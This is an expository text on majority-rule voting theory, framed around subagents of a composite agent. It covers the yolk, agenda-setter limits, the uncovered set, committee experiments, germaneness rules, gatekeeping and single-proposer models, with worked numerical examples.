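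Now she can reach any target. She moves the outcome outwards until it is more than 2r further from c than the target is, and then she proposes the target, which wins by the first part of the proof.

In the three-subagent example, the yolk is the circle inscribed in the triangle of ideal points, with its centre at about (2, 1.07) and a radius of about 1.07. The three proposals move the outcome's distance from the centre from 0.07 to 1.97, then to 3.53, and finally to 5.19. At that distance, the outcome loses to every point within about 3.05 of the centre, which includes the whole triangle.

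The proof relies on the outcome jumping across median lines, so it doesn't work for small movements. Subagents 1 and 2 would support a gradual move down from (2, 1) until it reached (2, 0), on the line between their ideal points. Any further step down would take it away from both of them. They accept (2, −0.9) only because they compare it with the starting point, (2, 1). Miller explains that this keeps a continuous path in two dimensions essentially inside the Pareto set, the set of points from which no move could help one subagent without hurting another. Here the Pareto set is the triangle formed by the three ideal points. The barrier seems to disappear in higher dimensions.

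### How far an agenda setter can get

McKelvey proved that these paths exist, but his theorem gives no probability that anyone will propose the right points in the right order, and no limit on how many votes a path might need. William Riker nevertheless concluded in 1980, partly from these results, that politics has no equilibria to predict.

*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) lists what a setter needs to use such a path. She has to know everyone's preferences, and the voters have to support proposals that are barely better than the current outcome. They must also vote without looking ahead, either because they are short-sighted or because she reveals her proposals one at a time. The status quo must enter the voting first, and there must be no limit on the number of proposals or on how much they differ. McKelvey had recognised most of these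 conditions himself.

The example easily fails the second condition. If each subagent ignored improvements smaller than 0.2, none of the first three proposals would pass. The setter would have to offer points closer to the lines, and each vote would move her a shorter distance.

Even when all the conditions hold, the size of the yolk limits what she can do. For a status quo at distance d from the centre, the next table gives the greatest distance from the centre that the outcome can reach.

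| Agenda | Greatest distance from the centre |
|---|---|
| One vote | d + 2r |
| k votes, with each proposal made after the last vote | d + 2kr |
| Agenda fixed in advance, foresighted voting | d + 4r |
| Status quo enters the voting last | d + 2r |

The second row assumes that the subagents don't look ahead. The last row holds with or without foresight, because the final vote is always against the status quo and only a point in the status quo's win set can beat it. In the three-subagent example, three votes could take the outcome at most 6.49 from the centre, and the path above gets to 5.19. If the subagents look ahead and the agenda is fixed, the limit is 4.35, so the setter couldn't reach (4.7, 5.5).

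Moving inwards is much easier. From any status quo, the setter needs at most two votes to reach any point closer to the centre. If the status quo is more than 2r from the centre, a single vote can bring the outcome to the centre itself. So if proposals came from many sources rather than only from a setter who wanted to move outwards, we should expect the outcome to drift towards the centre.

These limits also show why the loss of a core need not matter much. When the third of the five subagents moved from (2, 0) to (2, 0.3), the core disappeared and a cycle covered the whole plane. But the yolk's radius is only about 0.09, so a setter starting at the centre would need at least 28 votes to move the outcome five units away. McKelvey's theorem separates groups with an unbeaten point from those without one, whereas a setter's practical power grows gradually with r.

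Long outward steps also have to cross to the far side of the yolk, so a setter who wants to move the outcome far must send it back and forth across the space in ever wider swings. A rule against large changes makes this very slow. Feld and colleagues work out the case where r is 1 and no proposal may be more than 6 units from the current outcome. From a distance of 2, one vote can take the outcome out to 4, the same as without the rule. From 10, one vote can take it only to 10.58, and from 30, only to 30.20.

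Much therefore depends on how large the yolk usually is. In Miller's simulations, ideal points are drawn at random from a single cloud. Once the group has more than about a dozen members, the yolk shrinks as members join, and with several hundred its radius is about a quarter of what it is in most small groups. Clustered ideal points can make the yolk much larger. When 435 voters form two blocs of 218 and 217, the yolk is large and lies against the inner edge of the bigger bloc. If one voter in that bloc changes sides, the yolk jumps to the inner edge of the other bloc.

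An agenda setter can therefore most easily steer a composite that has only a few subagents or two nearly equal camps. A composite with hundreds of varied subagents may be hard to push away from the middle even if it has no core.

### The uncovered set

The yolk limits a setter who wants to move outwards, but it doesn't by itself predict where a group will end up. The uncovered set is an attempt to do so. It contains every point that no other point covers, in the same sense of covering used for fixed agendas. Each of its members can beat any other point in at most two steps, either directly or through a third point that it beats and that beats the other.

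The argument for expecting outcomes in the uncovered set is that a covered proposal is a poor choice for anyone who thinks ahead. If x covers y, then x beats y, and any proposal that beats x also beats y. A subagent that expects more proposals to follow therefore has little reason to back y. Nicholas Miller, who introduced the uncovered set in 1980, proved that foresighted voters reach it under the standard amendment procedure, where the winner of each vote meets the next proposal. Two candidates who care only about winning an election also choose platforms in it.

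The set is never empty, always lies within the Pareto set, and contains only the Condorcet winner if there is one. McKelvey proved in 1986 that all of it lies within 4r of the yolk's centre, and in Miller's computer examples its boundary was usually 2r to 2.5r from the centre. McKelvey's bound may exclude very little in a small group. For the three subagents above, a circle of radius 4r around the yolk's centre contains their entire triangle, so the bound adds nothing to the prediction that the outcome will be in the Pareto set.

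The uncovered set doesn't restrict every agenda setter either. In the example from Ali and colleagues, the adaptive setter got her favourite alternative even though the status quo covered it.

For years nobody could test the idea properly, because the set's exact shape was too hard to calculate. McKelvey had suggested laying a fine grid over the space and checking which grid points beat every other grid point in one or two steps. By the late 1990s ordinary desktop computers were fast enough to do this, and William Bianco and his co-authors used the method on committees whose members' preferences they knew.

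### Committees without a core

In the classic experiments, reported in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, Fiorina and Plott (1978) had five-member committees choose a point in a plane by majority vote and paid each member according to the point chosen. They ran three series and compared the results with the predictions of 16 theories from economics, sociology, political science and game theory. When a core existed, it predicted the outcomes best. The third series had no core, but the outcomes still varied less than some of the theory suggested. They wrote that the pattern "does not explode" and wondered whether some unknown theory might explain it.

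Committees playing for substantial money behaved quite differently from those with little to gain, so Fiorina and Plott doubted that we could learn much about politics from experiments with unmotivated subjects.

*A Theory Waiting to Be Discovered and Used* (Bianco, Lynch and colleagues, 2006) applied the grid method to these and other early experiments. Of the 15 committees in the third series, 12 had chosen a point inside the uncovered set, and one more a point very close to it. That was a better result than any of the original 16 theories had achieved. However, 15 committees is a small sample, and the reanalysis applied the theory to outcomes already known.

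The same group then ran 103 sessions of its own, reported in *The Constrained Instability of Majority Rule* (Bianco, Lynch and colleagues, 2008). Some sessions had five participants, who could send one another anonymous messages by computer. Others had 35, who used pencil and paper and had little or no communication. Each participant had an ideal point and earned less the further the final outcome was from it. Voting started from a point outside the Pareto set. A randomly chosen participant proposed a new point, everyone voted on it, and then they voted on whether to stop.

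Each design used two arrangements of ideal points to put the uncovered set in different places. The table gives the number of outcomes in each region. A near miss is an outcome within one grid unit of the uncovered set.

| Arrangement | Sessions | In the Pareto set | In the uncovered set | Including near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five players, first | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Five players, second | 28 | 26 | 17 | 21 |
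| 35 players, first | 25 | 25 | 10 | 16 |
| 35 players, second | 22 | 22 | 10 | 13 |

So the outcomes didn't scatter. All but two of the 103 were in the Pareto set, although every session had started outside it and none had a core. The evidence for the uncovered set is weaker. In the first arrangement every outcome fell inside it, but that is less impressive because it made up 64% of the Pareto set. The second arrangement was a harder test, because the uncovered set made up only 18% of the Pareto set, and it still contained 61% of the outcomes. But most of the outcomes in the large groups fell outside it, and over all four arrangements about a quarter missed it even when near misses count as hits. The later claim by Bianco and colleagues that majority rule confines choices to the uncovered set is stronger than these results support.

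People might also simply prefer central points, in which case any theory that predicts a central region would do well. A further test compared the uncovered set with the strong point, the point with the smallest win set, by dividing the plane into quarters around the strong point. Quarters that contained more of the uncovered set also contained more of the outcomes, and the difference was statistically significant. If outcomes had only clustered around the strong point, each quarter should have held about the same number.

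One case from outside the laboratory is the US Senate's 1974 debate on federal school funding and busing to integrate schools. The Democratic leadership's original bill was very liberal on both issues. Four amendments moved it into the uncovered set, as estimated from the senators' positions. The final version lay outside the region that the majority party would have chosen by itself, so its leaders don't seem to have controlled the result.

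A core may matter less to behaviour than the theorem and the early experiments suggest. *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016) reused two of Fiorina and Plott's arrangements but had each committee make several decisions with the same preferences. The outcomes moved away from the core as the experiment went on, and committees without a core behaved no differently from committees with one. The results also suggest that findings from single decisions may not apply to subagents that vote together repeatedly.

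The committees in the 2008 experiments could also vote to adjourn. A majority did so at the end of each session, even though some majority would have gained by moving to another point, whatever point the committee had reached. Adjourning may have been sensible, since a randomly chosen member would have made the next proposal and could have left them worse off. Under pure majority rule they couldn't have protected the outcome this way, because anyone could have made another proposal at any time.

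## Jurisdictions and germaneness rules

Most legislatures restrict who can propose what, and when. They divide their work among committees, limit what an amendment may change, and treat most votes as final. Some political scientists think laws last more because of restrictions like these than because members agree.

The economist Gordon Tullock raised the puzzle in a 1981 article called "Why So Much Stability?" If majority cycles run through almost every outcome, each new law should soon lose to another. Yet legislatures pass acts without endless delay, and those acts stay in force for years. LegBranch's *Things Institutionalists Know that You Should* (2011) quotes Tullock's remark that theory and reality seemed "not only out of contact, but actually in sharp conflict."

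His answer was vote trading, in which members support one another's proposals. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast published a reply the same year, with encouragement from Tullock, who edited the journal. They objected that a legislator who has already received the votes she wanted can refuse to return the favour, and no court will enforce the trade. A reputation for keeping one's word helps, but not always enough. Members would also have to negotiate a new trade for each occasion and provide for everything that might go wrong. A standing rule binds everyone and covers all recurring cases, so Shepsle and Weingast looked for the source of stability in rules about who may propose what.

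We can't tell which answer is right from the fact that laws last. LegBranch argues that a new majority would not be enough for American politicians to keep their promise to repeal the recent health care law. But repeal needed the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president, which is a different obstacle from a committee's control over an issue. Tullock himself had suggested in 1967 that majority voting normally reaches a definite and fairly satisfactory outcome even without special rules. Feld and Grofman (1988), in *Majority rule outcomes and the structure of debate*, agree with him, at least for large groups, where the yolk tends to be small. So rules may be only part of the explanation for stable laws, though it is easier to show what they can do in principle.

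### Proposals that can upset an outcome

Shepsle and Weingast define a stable outcome in terms of the proposals that could replace it. Suppose x is the status quo, and consider any coalition of one or more subagents.

1. The set g(x) contains the alternatives that the rules entitle this coalition to propose.
2. The set P(x) contains the alternatives in g(x) that every member of the coalition prefers to x. These are the proposals it is both entitled and willing to make.
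3. The win set W(x) contains the alternatives that a majority of all the subagents prefers to x.
4. The status quo is vulnerable if, for some coalition, W(x) and P(x) have an alternative in common.

A structure-induced equilibrium is an outcome x that is not vulnerable, meaning that W(x) ∩ P(x) = ∅ for every coalition. W(x) itself doesn't have to be empty. There may be many alternatives that a majority prefers to x, as long as nobody who would like to propose one of them has the right to do so.

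Under pure majority rule, g(x) contains every alternative for every coalition. If some alternative y is in W(x), the majority that prefers y to x is both entitled and willing to propose it, so x is vulnerable. An outcome is therefore an equilibrium only if its win set is empty, which means it is in the core. In a plane the core is usually empty, so pure majority rule usually has no equilibrium.

Restricting proposals can change this even in the three-subagent cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Suppose only subagent 1, which prefers A to B and B to C, may make proposals.

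| Status quo | W(x) | P(x) for subagent 1 | In both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | nothing | nothing |
| B | A | A | A |
| C | B | A and B | B |

Only A is an equilibrium. Subagents 2 and 3 would vote to replace it with C, but they can't propose C, and subagent 1 doesn't want to. If the composite starts at C, subagent 1 proposes B and then A, and both proposals pass. The composite now settles on subagent 1's favourite. Giving the same right to subagent 2 instead would make B the equilibrium, and giving it to subagent 3 would make C the equilibrium.

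Under this definition, removing a right to propose can create equilibria but never eliminate them. A rule that forbade all proposals would make every outcome an equilibrium, including outcomes that all the subagents hate. A useful set of rules must therefore do more than guarantee that an equilibrium exists. It should leave few equilibria and let the composite reach one of them from a bad starting point.

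### Committees, jurisdictions and amendments

In 1979, two years before the reply to Tullock, Shepsle published a model with three kinds of rule. A committee system assigns the members of a group to smaller bodies. A jurisdictional arrangement divides the issues among these committees, and each may make proposals only on its own issues. An amendment control rule determines how far the whole group may change a committee's proposal before the final vote. Shepsle used the language of legislatures but thought the concepts would apply to many kinds of organisation. In a composite agent, a committee could be a single subagent with the sole right to propose changes on one issue.

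The amendment rule can matter as much as the jurisdiction. In the spatial example, the three subagents have ideal points at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 3). Suppose the status quo is (0.5, 0) and only subagent 2, whose ideal value on the first issue is 4, may propose changes to that issue.

Under a closed rule, nobody may amend the proposal. Subagent 3 most prefers the value 2 and prefers anything between 0.5 and 3.5 to the status quo, so subagent 2 can propose 3.4 and win with subagent 3's vote.

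Under a germaneness rule, an amendment may change only the issues that the original proposal concerns. Subagents 1 and 3 can amend 3.4 to 2, which then beats the status quo with the votes of subagents 2 and 3. No further amendment on the first issue can beat 2, because 2 is the median. The committee still does better than it would at 0.5, but it gains much less than it would under a closed rule.

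Under an open rule, an amendment may change any issue. Once subagent 2 has made a proposal, the others can amend the second issue as well, and their amendments can move the proposal to any point in the plane. Every version of the proposal then loses to some amendment, so jurisdictions alone don't remove the cycle.

Krehbiel's *Sophisticated Committees and Structure-Induced Equilibria in Congress* extends Shepsle's theory to committees that look ahead. Such a committee considers others' preferences and how they would amend its proposal before deciding whether to make one. If it would lose from the likely amendments, it may prefer to propose nothing, which can make outcomes other than the median stable.

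### One issue at a time

Shepsle's main result says that single-issue jurisdictions and a germaneness rule together guarantee an equilibrium. It needs four assumptions:

1. Each issue is a scale with a lowest and a highest value, and every combination of values is possible.
2. Each subagent's utility changes continuously from one outcome to the next. It is also strictly quasi-concave, meaning that any outcome on the straight line between two others is better than the worse of the two.
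3. Each jurisdiction covers exactly one issue.
4. Amendments must be germane.

Under these assumptions, at least one structure-induced equilibrium exists, whichever subagents sit on the committees. The second assumption makes preferences single-peaked along every straight line, so Black's result for alternatives on a line applies to each issue when all the others are held fixed.

The proof is short when preferences are separable, meaning that what a subagent wants on one issue doesn't depend on how the other issues are settled. Each subagent then has one favourite value on each issue. Let x* be the outcome that takes the median of these favourite values on each issue.

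Any proposal or amendment that is in order moves x* away from the median on a single issue, and it fails for the same reason as a move away from the median on a line. So W(x*) contains no alternative that differs from x* on only one issue. Since g(x*) contains only such alternatives, the two sets are disjoint, as are W(x*) and P(x*) for any coalition.

With an odd number of subagents, x* is also the only equilibrium if every subagent may make proposals on every issue, one issue at a time. If an issue is set at any other value, the subagent with the median favourite on that issue can propose that favourite and win. The composite reaches x* whichever issue it takes up first. With committees, some other outcomes can also be equilibria because no member of the committee in charge wants to propose a change that would pass.

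If preferences aren't separable, the median on one issue can move when another issue changes, so the argument needs a few more steps. For any outcome, we can find the median of the subagents' favourite values on each issue, holding the other issues fixed. Together these medians form a new outcome, which varies continuously with the original one. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem therefore guarantees that at least one outcome is mapped to itself. At that outcome every issue is already at its median given the others, so the argument for x* applies again.

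De Donder, Le Breton and Peluso (2010), in *Majority Voting in Multidimensional Policy Spaces*, call such an outcome a Kramer-Shepsle equilibrium, because the political scientist Gerald Kramer developed the idea independently. They confirm that it is unique in the standard spatial model, where subagents differ in their ideal points but have indifference curves of the same shape. In that model, it also matches the result of voting on the issues in sequence, in either order. When the shapes differ, there can be several equilibria, and some may not match the result of any sequence.

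The median-by-issue result is older than Shepsle's model. Feld and Grofman trace it to work by Duncan Black and R. A. Newing in 1951, with later versions by Joseph Kadane and by Kramer. Shepsle connected it to committees and the rules that govern them. In *Shepsle and Weingast Corpus, Including Three Unpublished Papers from 1980-1981*, Weingast says it was unclear for a while whether structure-induced equilibria exist more generally. He and Shepsle wrote a long paper whose first half proved that they do, but they published only the second half.

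In the spatial example, the subagents' favourite values on the first issue are 0, 4 and 2, so the median is 2. On the second issue they are 0, 0 and 3, so the median is 0. The equilibrium is therefore (2, 0). The table gives each subagent's distance from that outcome and from three alternatives.

| Outcome | Subagent 1 | Subagent 2 | Subagent 3 | Prefer it to (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | |
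| (1.5, 0) | 1.50 | 2.50 | 3.04 | 1 |
| (2, 0.8) | 2.15 | 2.15 | 2.20 | 3 |
| (1.5, 0.8) | 1.70 | 2.62 | 2.26 | 1 and 3 |

Subagents 1 and 3 would both gain from the package (1.5, 0.8), but it changes two issues at once, so nobody may propose it. They can't pass it in two steps either, because each half loses on its own. Subagent 3 votes against the change on the first issue, and subagent 1 against the change on the second. The equilibrium lasts only as long as these two subagents can't use their majority to suspend the rule.

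The same rule stops the agenda setter who led this composite from (2, 1) to (4.7, 5.5) and left everyone worse off. She could still make her first proposal, (2, −0.9), because it changed only the second issue, but the others could now amend it to (2, 0). Her second proposal changed both issues, so it would be out of order. If the composite were already at (4.7, 5.5), two votes would move it to (2, 0), with subagents 1 and 3 reducing the first value and subagents 1 and 2 reducing the second.

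Feld and Grofman describe committee jurisdictions with a germaneness requirement as roughly equivalent to deciding one issue at a time. The equivalence is only rough, partly because the written jurisdictions of most US House committees have listed 10 to 15 specific issues. If one committee were responsible for both issues in the example, a bill could concern both, the package (1.5, 0.8) would be in order, and (2, 0) would no longer be stable. Broad jurisdictions matter less if members' views on all of a committee's issues line up along one scale, such as how much to spend. The theorem depends on the number of dimensions along which preferences vary, which may be far smaller than the number of subjects listed in a committee's jurisdiction.

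### Packages that nearly everyone wants

In the example, two of the three subagents support the forbidden package. With more issues, a germaneness rule can keep in place an outcome that every subagent would vote to replace.

Suppose a composite has three subagents and three projects. Each subagent wants to spend one unit on its own project and nothing on the other two, so their ideal points are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). On each project, two of the three subagents prefer to spend 0, so the median-by-issue outcome is (0, 0, 0) and the composite spends nothing.

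Each subagent is at a distance of 1 from this outcome. If the composite spent a third of a unit on each project, each distance would fall to about 0.82, so all three subagents would vote for that package. But a proposal to fund a single project always loses by two votes to one. The structure-induced equilibrium therefore lies outside the Pareto set. The subagents could fix this by trading votes, but only if they trusted one another to vote for all three projects. Because the votes are separate, the subagent whose project passes first gets what it wanted before it has to vote for the others.

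Two issues are enough to cause a problem nearly as bad if the subagents weight them differently. Suppose three subagents have ideal points at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). If each preferred closer outcomes, (1, 1) would be a Condorcet winner. Now suppose each subagent wants to minimise the sum of its squared distances on the two issues, but subagent 1 counts the second issue double and subagent 3 counts the first double. The median on each issue is still 1, so (1, 1) is still the equilibrium under a germaneness rule.

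The package (1.1, 0.9) moves the outcome further from subagent 1 on the first issue and closer on the second, which subagent 1 cares about more. It moves the outcome further from subagent 3 on the second issue and closer on the first, which subagent 3 cares about more. Both of their sums fall from 3 to 2.83, and only subagent 2 prefers to stay at (1, 1).

De Donder and colleagues prove a general version of this for a continuous population whose members differ in a single trait, such as how much they value public spending. If people with more of the trait want more of both policies and also give relatively more weight to one of them, there is generally no Condorcet winner. In most cases, for any pair of policies, there is a small change to both that almost everyone would support. A group can therefore lack a core even when its members' preferences follow a simple pattern, and almost all of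 them may prefer some other package to the outcome they reach by voting on each policy separately.

These examples weaken the case that the rule produces good decisions, but not the case that it produces stable ones. A germaneness rule blocks packages that an agenda setter could use to lead the composite to a bad outcome, but it also blocks packages that would help every subagent, because both kinds combine separate issues.

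### Dividing the issues differently

The median-by-issue outcome also depends on how the issues are defined. Suppose the two numbers in the spatial example are the hours the composite spends on two tasks. It could decide the hours for each task separately, as above, or it could decide the total and how many more hours the second task gets than the first. Either pair of numbers can describe every possible outcome.

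| Favourite value | Task 1 | Task 2 | Total | Task 2 minus task 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subagent 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Subagent 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Median | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

When the composite votes on each task separately, it spends two hours on the first and none on the second. If it instead votes on the total and the difference, it spends four hours and divides them equally, so the equilibrium moves from (2, 0) to (2, 2). The subagents' preferences are the same in both cases, and only the axes of the vote have rotated, by 45 degrees.

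Subagent 3 benefits from the new division because its distance from the outcome falls from 3 to 1. The other two are now 2.83 away instead of 2 and would vote to go back to (2, 0). But that motion would change both the total and the difference, so it is out of order under the new division. Each division's germaneness rule protects its own equilibrium, even though (2, 0) beats the other equilibrium in a direct vote.

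Feld and Grofman use academic hiring to illustrate the problem. A department may decide first how senior the new colleague should be, and then whether to look for a theorist or an empirical researcher. It could instead decide on the candidate's political outlook and on whether the research should address classic big questions or applied problems. If junior empirical researchers tend to do applied work and senior theorists tend to ask the big questions, the second pair of dimensions could be roughly the first pair rotated by 45 degrees. Feld and Grofman suspect that some of the apparently irrational haggling over procedure in faculty meetings occurs because members implicitly understand that how a decision is divided affects the result.

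Feld and Grofman also work out how much the choice of dimensions can affect the result. Each median-by-issue outcome in a plane is the point where two median lines cross at a right angle, and each line passes through some subagent's ideal point. If these ideal points are I and J, the outcome lies on the circle that has the segment from I to J as its diameter, because the lines cross at a right angle. For three subagents, the possible outcomes are the parts of three such circles that lie inside the triangle of ideal points. They call this the Schattschneider set, after the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who stressed how much depends on the dimensions along which people divide.

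The yolk limits the size of this set. Every median line passes within r of the yolk's centre, where r is the yolk's radius. Two perpendicular median lines at distances a and b from the centre meet √(a² + b²) away from it, which is at most √2 · r. With m issues, the same calculation gives a bound of √m · r. In the example, every division of the two issues gives an outcome within about 1.51 of the centre, and the outcomes (2, 0) and (2, 2) are 1.07 and 0.93 away. Under pure majority rule, three votes moved the same composite to a distance of 5.19.

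Feld and Grofman conclude that the choice of dimensions usually makes only a small difference, which participants may do better to tolerate than to fight over. They also say that voting one issue at a time always selects the Condorcet winner when there is one, and that in two dimensions it always leads to a point in the uncovered set. When there is no Condorcet winner, the outcome is still easy to defend, because on each issue a majority prefers its position to any other. People are unlikely to notice that it would lose to some package of changes on several issues.

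The limit of √m · r is most reassuring for large groups with few issues. It grows with the number of issues, reaching 5r with 25, and the yolk is often large when a group is small or has two nearly equal camps. For three subagents, however, the limit is never more than √2 · r, because any three ideal points lie in one plane. The limit also assumes that each subagent simply prefers closer outcomes. If the subagents weigh the issues differently, turning the axes can make separable preferences non-separable, and the calculation no longer applies.

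Dividing the decision into different issues can also undo some of the harm from a germaneness rule. In the example with three projects, suppose the composite votes on total spending as one issue. All three subagents want a total of 1, so it spends 1 instead of nothing. Suppose it then divides the money by voting first on the difference between projects 1 and 2, and then on how much those two projects together get compared with twice the amount for project 3. The medians give (0.5, 0.5, 0), and no other outcome would be better for everyone. But subagent 3 gets nothing for its project and is worse off than when the composite spent nothing. If the composite had singled out project 1 in the last vote instead, subagent 1 would have been left out.

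The subagents therefore have a reason to disagree about the division even when they all see the advantage of having one. Feld and Grofman show that, with three voters, majority preferences over the outcomes in the Schattschneider set form a cycle. If the composite chose a division by majority vote, it could cycle through divisions as it did through outcomes.

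## Voting order, gatekeeping and proposal rights

A composite can avoid arguing over how to divide its issues by voting on whole outcomes and instead fixing the order of the votes, setting a minimum size for changes, or limiting who may bring a proposal to a vote. Rules about order and size needn't favour any particular subagent, but a right to propose or to block usually does. Most of the examples below use the same three subagents as before, with ideal points at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 3), and start from a status quo of (2, 1).

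### Voting on the status quo last

If the last vote is between the status quo, x0, and the winner of the earlier votes, the result is either x0 or a point in W(x0). An agenda setter can no longer move the composite from (2, 1) to (4.7, 5.5) in one sitting, because (4.7, 5.5) would have to face (2, 1) in the last vote and would lose unanimously.

The outcomes that remain possible form three petals around (2, 1), one for each pair of subagents, with tips near (2, −1), (0.15, 2.23) and (3.85, 2.23). A majority prefers any change from (2, 1) to one of these outcomes, but the change can leave the outvoted subagent worse off. For example, if subagents 1 and 3 adopt (0.2, 2.2), subagent 2's distance from the outcome rises from 2.24 to 4.39.

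However, the rule limits only a single sitting. If (2, −0.9) wins today, it will be the status quo tomorrow, and the setter can follow her old path one sitting at a time. The rule alone therefore doesn't make (2, 1) a structure-induced equilibrium, since a majority that prefers another point may still propose it. Something else has to keep the composite from reopening the decision.

If a committee's bill, B, always enters second to last, a successful amendment has to beat B and then x0, so it must lie in both W(B) and W(x0). Suppose subagent 3 is the committee and proposes (2.5, 1.3), which it and subagent 2 prefer to the status quo. The table gives each subagent's distance from the bill and from three possible amendments.

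| Outcome | Subagent 1 | Subagent 2 | Subagent 3 | Beats the bill? | Beats the status quo? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo (2, 1) | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.00 | no | |
| Bill (2.5, 1.3) | 2.82 | 1.98 | 1.77 | | yes |
| (2.4, 0.9) | 2.56 | 1.84 | 2.14 | yes | no |
| (2.4, 1.1) | 2.64 | 1.94 | 1.94 | yes | yes |
| (2.1, 0) | 2.10 | 1.90 | 3.00 | yes | yes |

Short-sighted subagents would choose the amendment (2.4, 0.9) over the bill, then reject it in the last vote, leaving the status quo. Subagent 1 prefers the status quo to the bill, so it has a reason to propose this amendment even though the amendment can't pass. Shepsle and Weingast (1987), in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, call such a proposal a killer amendment. If subagent 2 looks ahead, it sees that the choice is between the bill and the status quo, and it votes the amendment down. The other two amendments can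 become the final outcome, so writing the bill gives subagent 3 some influence over the result but not control.

### A minimum size for changes

Tullock suggested banning very small changes, both within a sitting and from one sitting to the next. If a cycle near the middle of the group consists of small moves, a minimum size for changes might stop it.

Whether a minimum size for proposed changes can produce a stable outcome depends on r, the radius of the yolk. The reflection argument behind the chaos theorem shows that some majority always supports a change of nearly 2r or more, so if the minimum is below 2r, every outcome can be defeated. If the minimum is above 2r, the centre of the yolk is stable because it beats every point more than 2r away.

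So the ban gives no general guarantee. For the three subagents, the minimum would have to exceed 2.14, which is more than half the distance between any two of their ideal points. For the five subagents whose core disappeared after a slight sideways move, a minimum of 0.2 would be enough. But a group like that is already hard to push far from its centre, so the composite has less need of the ban.

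### Gatekeeping

A gatekeeper decides whether any bill on a subject reaches a vote. A gatekeeper will let a bill through only if it prefers the bill to the status quo and, if it looks ahead, only if it also prefers whatever the others will turn the bill into. Suppose subagent 3 is both the gatekeeper and the author of the bill above, and the others may amend freely. Subagent 3 would like (2.5, 1.3) to pass, but subagents 1 and 2 can replace it with (2.1, 0), which leaves subagent 3 at a distance of 3.00 instead of 2.00. Shepsle and Weingast say that a committee in this position gets "rolled". Subagent 3 may therefore prefer to keep the gate closed, so its power is mainly to preserve the status quo.

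Gatekeeping can leave every subagent worse off. Suppose three subagents have ideal points at 2, 5 and 9 on a line, and the subagent at 9 decides whether a bill reaches a vote. If the status quo is 12, all three prefer 9. But the other two would amend any bill to 5, the median. The gatekeeper is four units from 5 and only three from 12, so it blocks the bill and the composite stays at 12. The gatekeeper would do the same for any status quo between 5 and 13.

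A veto at the end of the process would be better for all three. The subagents at 2 and 5 could then pass 6.1, knowing that the subagent at 9 would accept it because it is slightly closer to 9 than 12 is. *Gatekeeping* (Crombez, Groseclose and Krehbiel, 2005) surveys governmental institutions and finds that formal gatekeeping rights are rare or nonexistent, although political scientists routinely put them in their models. The paper also compares several two-stage procedures and finds gatekeeping Pareto-inferior to another arrangement, which may be one reason few institutions adopt it.

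### A single proposer

Under a closed rule, the gatekeeper does not risk amendments. If subagent 3 may make one proposal under this rule, it can choose (2.75, 1.85). Subagent 2 accepts because the proposal is very slightly closer to its ideal point than the status quo is. Subagent 3's distance from its own ideal point falls from 2.00 to 1.37.

Fain, in *The Existence of Institutional Equilibria and the Possibility of Manipulation*, studied a chairman with a weaker power. He can't name the outcome, but he can require it to lie on a straight line through the status quo, in a direction he chooses. Each subagent has a single favourite point on any such line, so the median favourite is stable. Suppose subagent 3 is the chairman and chooses the diagonal on which both values rise together. The three favourites are (0.5, −0.5), (2.5, 1.5) and (3, 2). The median is (2.5, 1.5), which is 1.58 from the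 chairman's ideal point. Fain finds that such a chairman has limited power to get a given point approved but can in effect veto anything he likes less than the status quo.

Suppose only subagent 3 may make proposals, and it may make as many as it likes, one after another. If the others are short-sighted, it needs only two to reach its ideal point, (2, 3). Subagent 1 first helps it pass (0.3, 2.1), which is 4.25 from subagent 2's ideal point. Subagent 2 then helps it pass (2, 3), which is closer, at 3.61. Subagent 3 stops there, because it wants no further change.

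The proposer's ideal point is also the only equilibrium in this example. If the outcome isn't on the segment between the ideal points of subagents 1 and 3, some other point is closer to both ideal points, so subagent 3 can propose it and win. The same holds for subagents 2 and 3. The two segments meet only at subagent 3's ideal point, so subagent 3 can propose a winning alternative to any other outcome.

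A sole proposer is much weaker when the alternatives lie on a line. If only the subagent at 9 may propose, every outcome from 5 to 9 is stable, because the subagents at 2 and 5 reject any further increase. Voters' foresight can also weaken the proposer. In the plane, subagents 1 and 2 both prefer (2, 1) to (2, 3), so they would reject (0.3, 2.1) if they knew that (2, 3) would come next and that nothing worse would follow a refusal. But Ali and colleagues showed that a proposer who adapts her proposals can often get her favourite outcome even when voters look ahead.

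### Take it or leave it

How much a proposer can get from a single offer depends on what happens if the voters reject it. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analyzed this for local referendums on public spending. An agency that wants the largest possible budget makes a proposal, which voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, the law determines the budget, which might be zero or the same as last year's.

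Suppose three subagents have ideal budgets of 2, 5 and 9, prefer budgets closer to their ideal, and vote yes when indifferent. The agency has no vote.

| Fall-back budget | Largest budget the agency can get |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 |

With a fall-back of 2, the median subagent is three units short of its ideal budget of 5, so it will accept any budget up to 8. The subagent at 9 also votes yes, and a budget of 8 passes. For any fall-back q below 5, the agency gets 10 − q, so its budget rises by one unit for each unit the fall-back drops. With a fall-back of 5 or more, no increase can pass and the agency keeps the fall-back budget. If anyone could propose a budget, the outcome would be 5 in every row.

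With a fall-back of zero, the agency gets 10 although all three subagents would prefer 9. They might be better off if the agency could spend some money without their approval, since a guaranteed budget of 4 would cut the final budget from 10 to 6. Romer and Rosenthal made the same point about "zero-base" budgeting, under which a programme starts from nothing at each review. The reform was meant to cut spending but could increase it by making the alternative to an agency's proposal worse. Similarly, if only one subagent in a composite agent can draft plans, it would have the most power when doing nothing would be a disaster.

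Romer and Rosenthal also described a possible test. Oregon school districts could levy a certain amount without a vote, and that amount depended on the district's tax base in 1916. If the model is right, districts with a large tax base in 1916 should later spend less than similar districts with a small one. If proposers compete freely, the 1916 tax base should make no difference. They were still developing the statistical test when they published the model.

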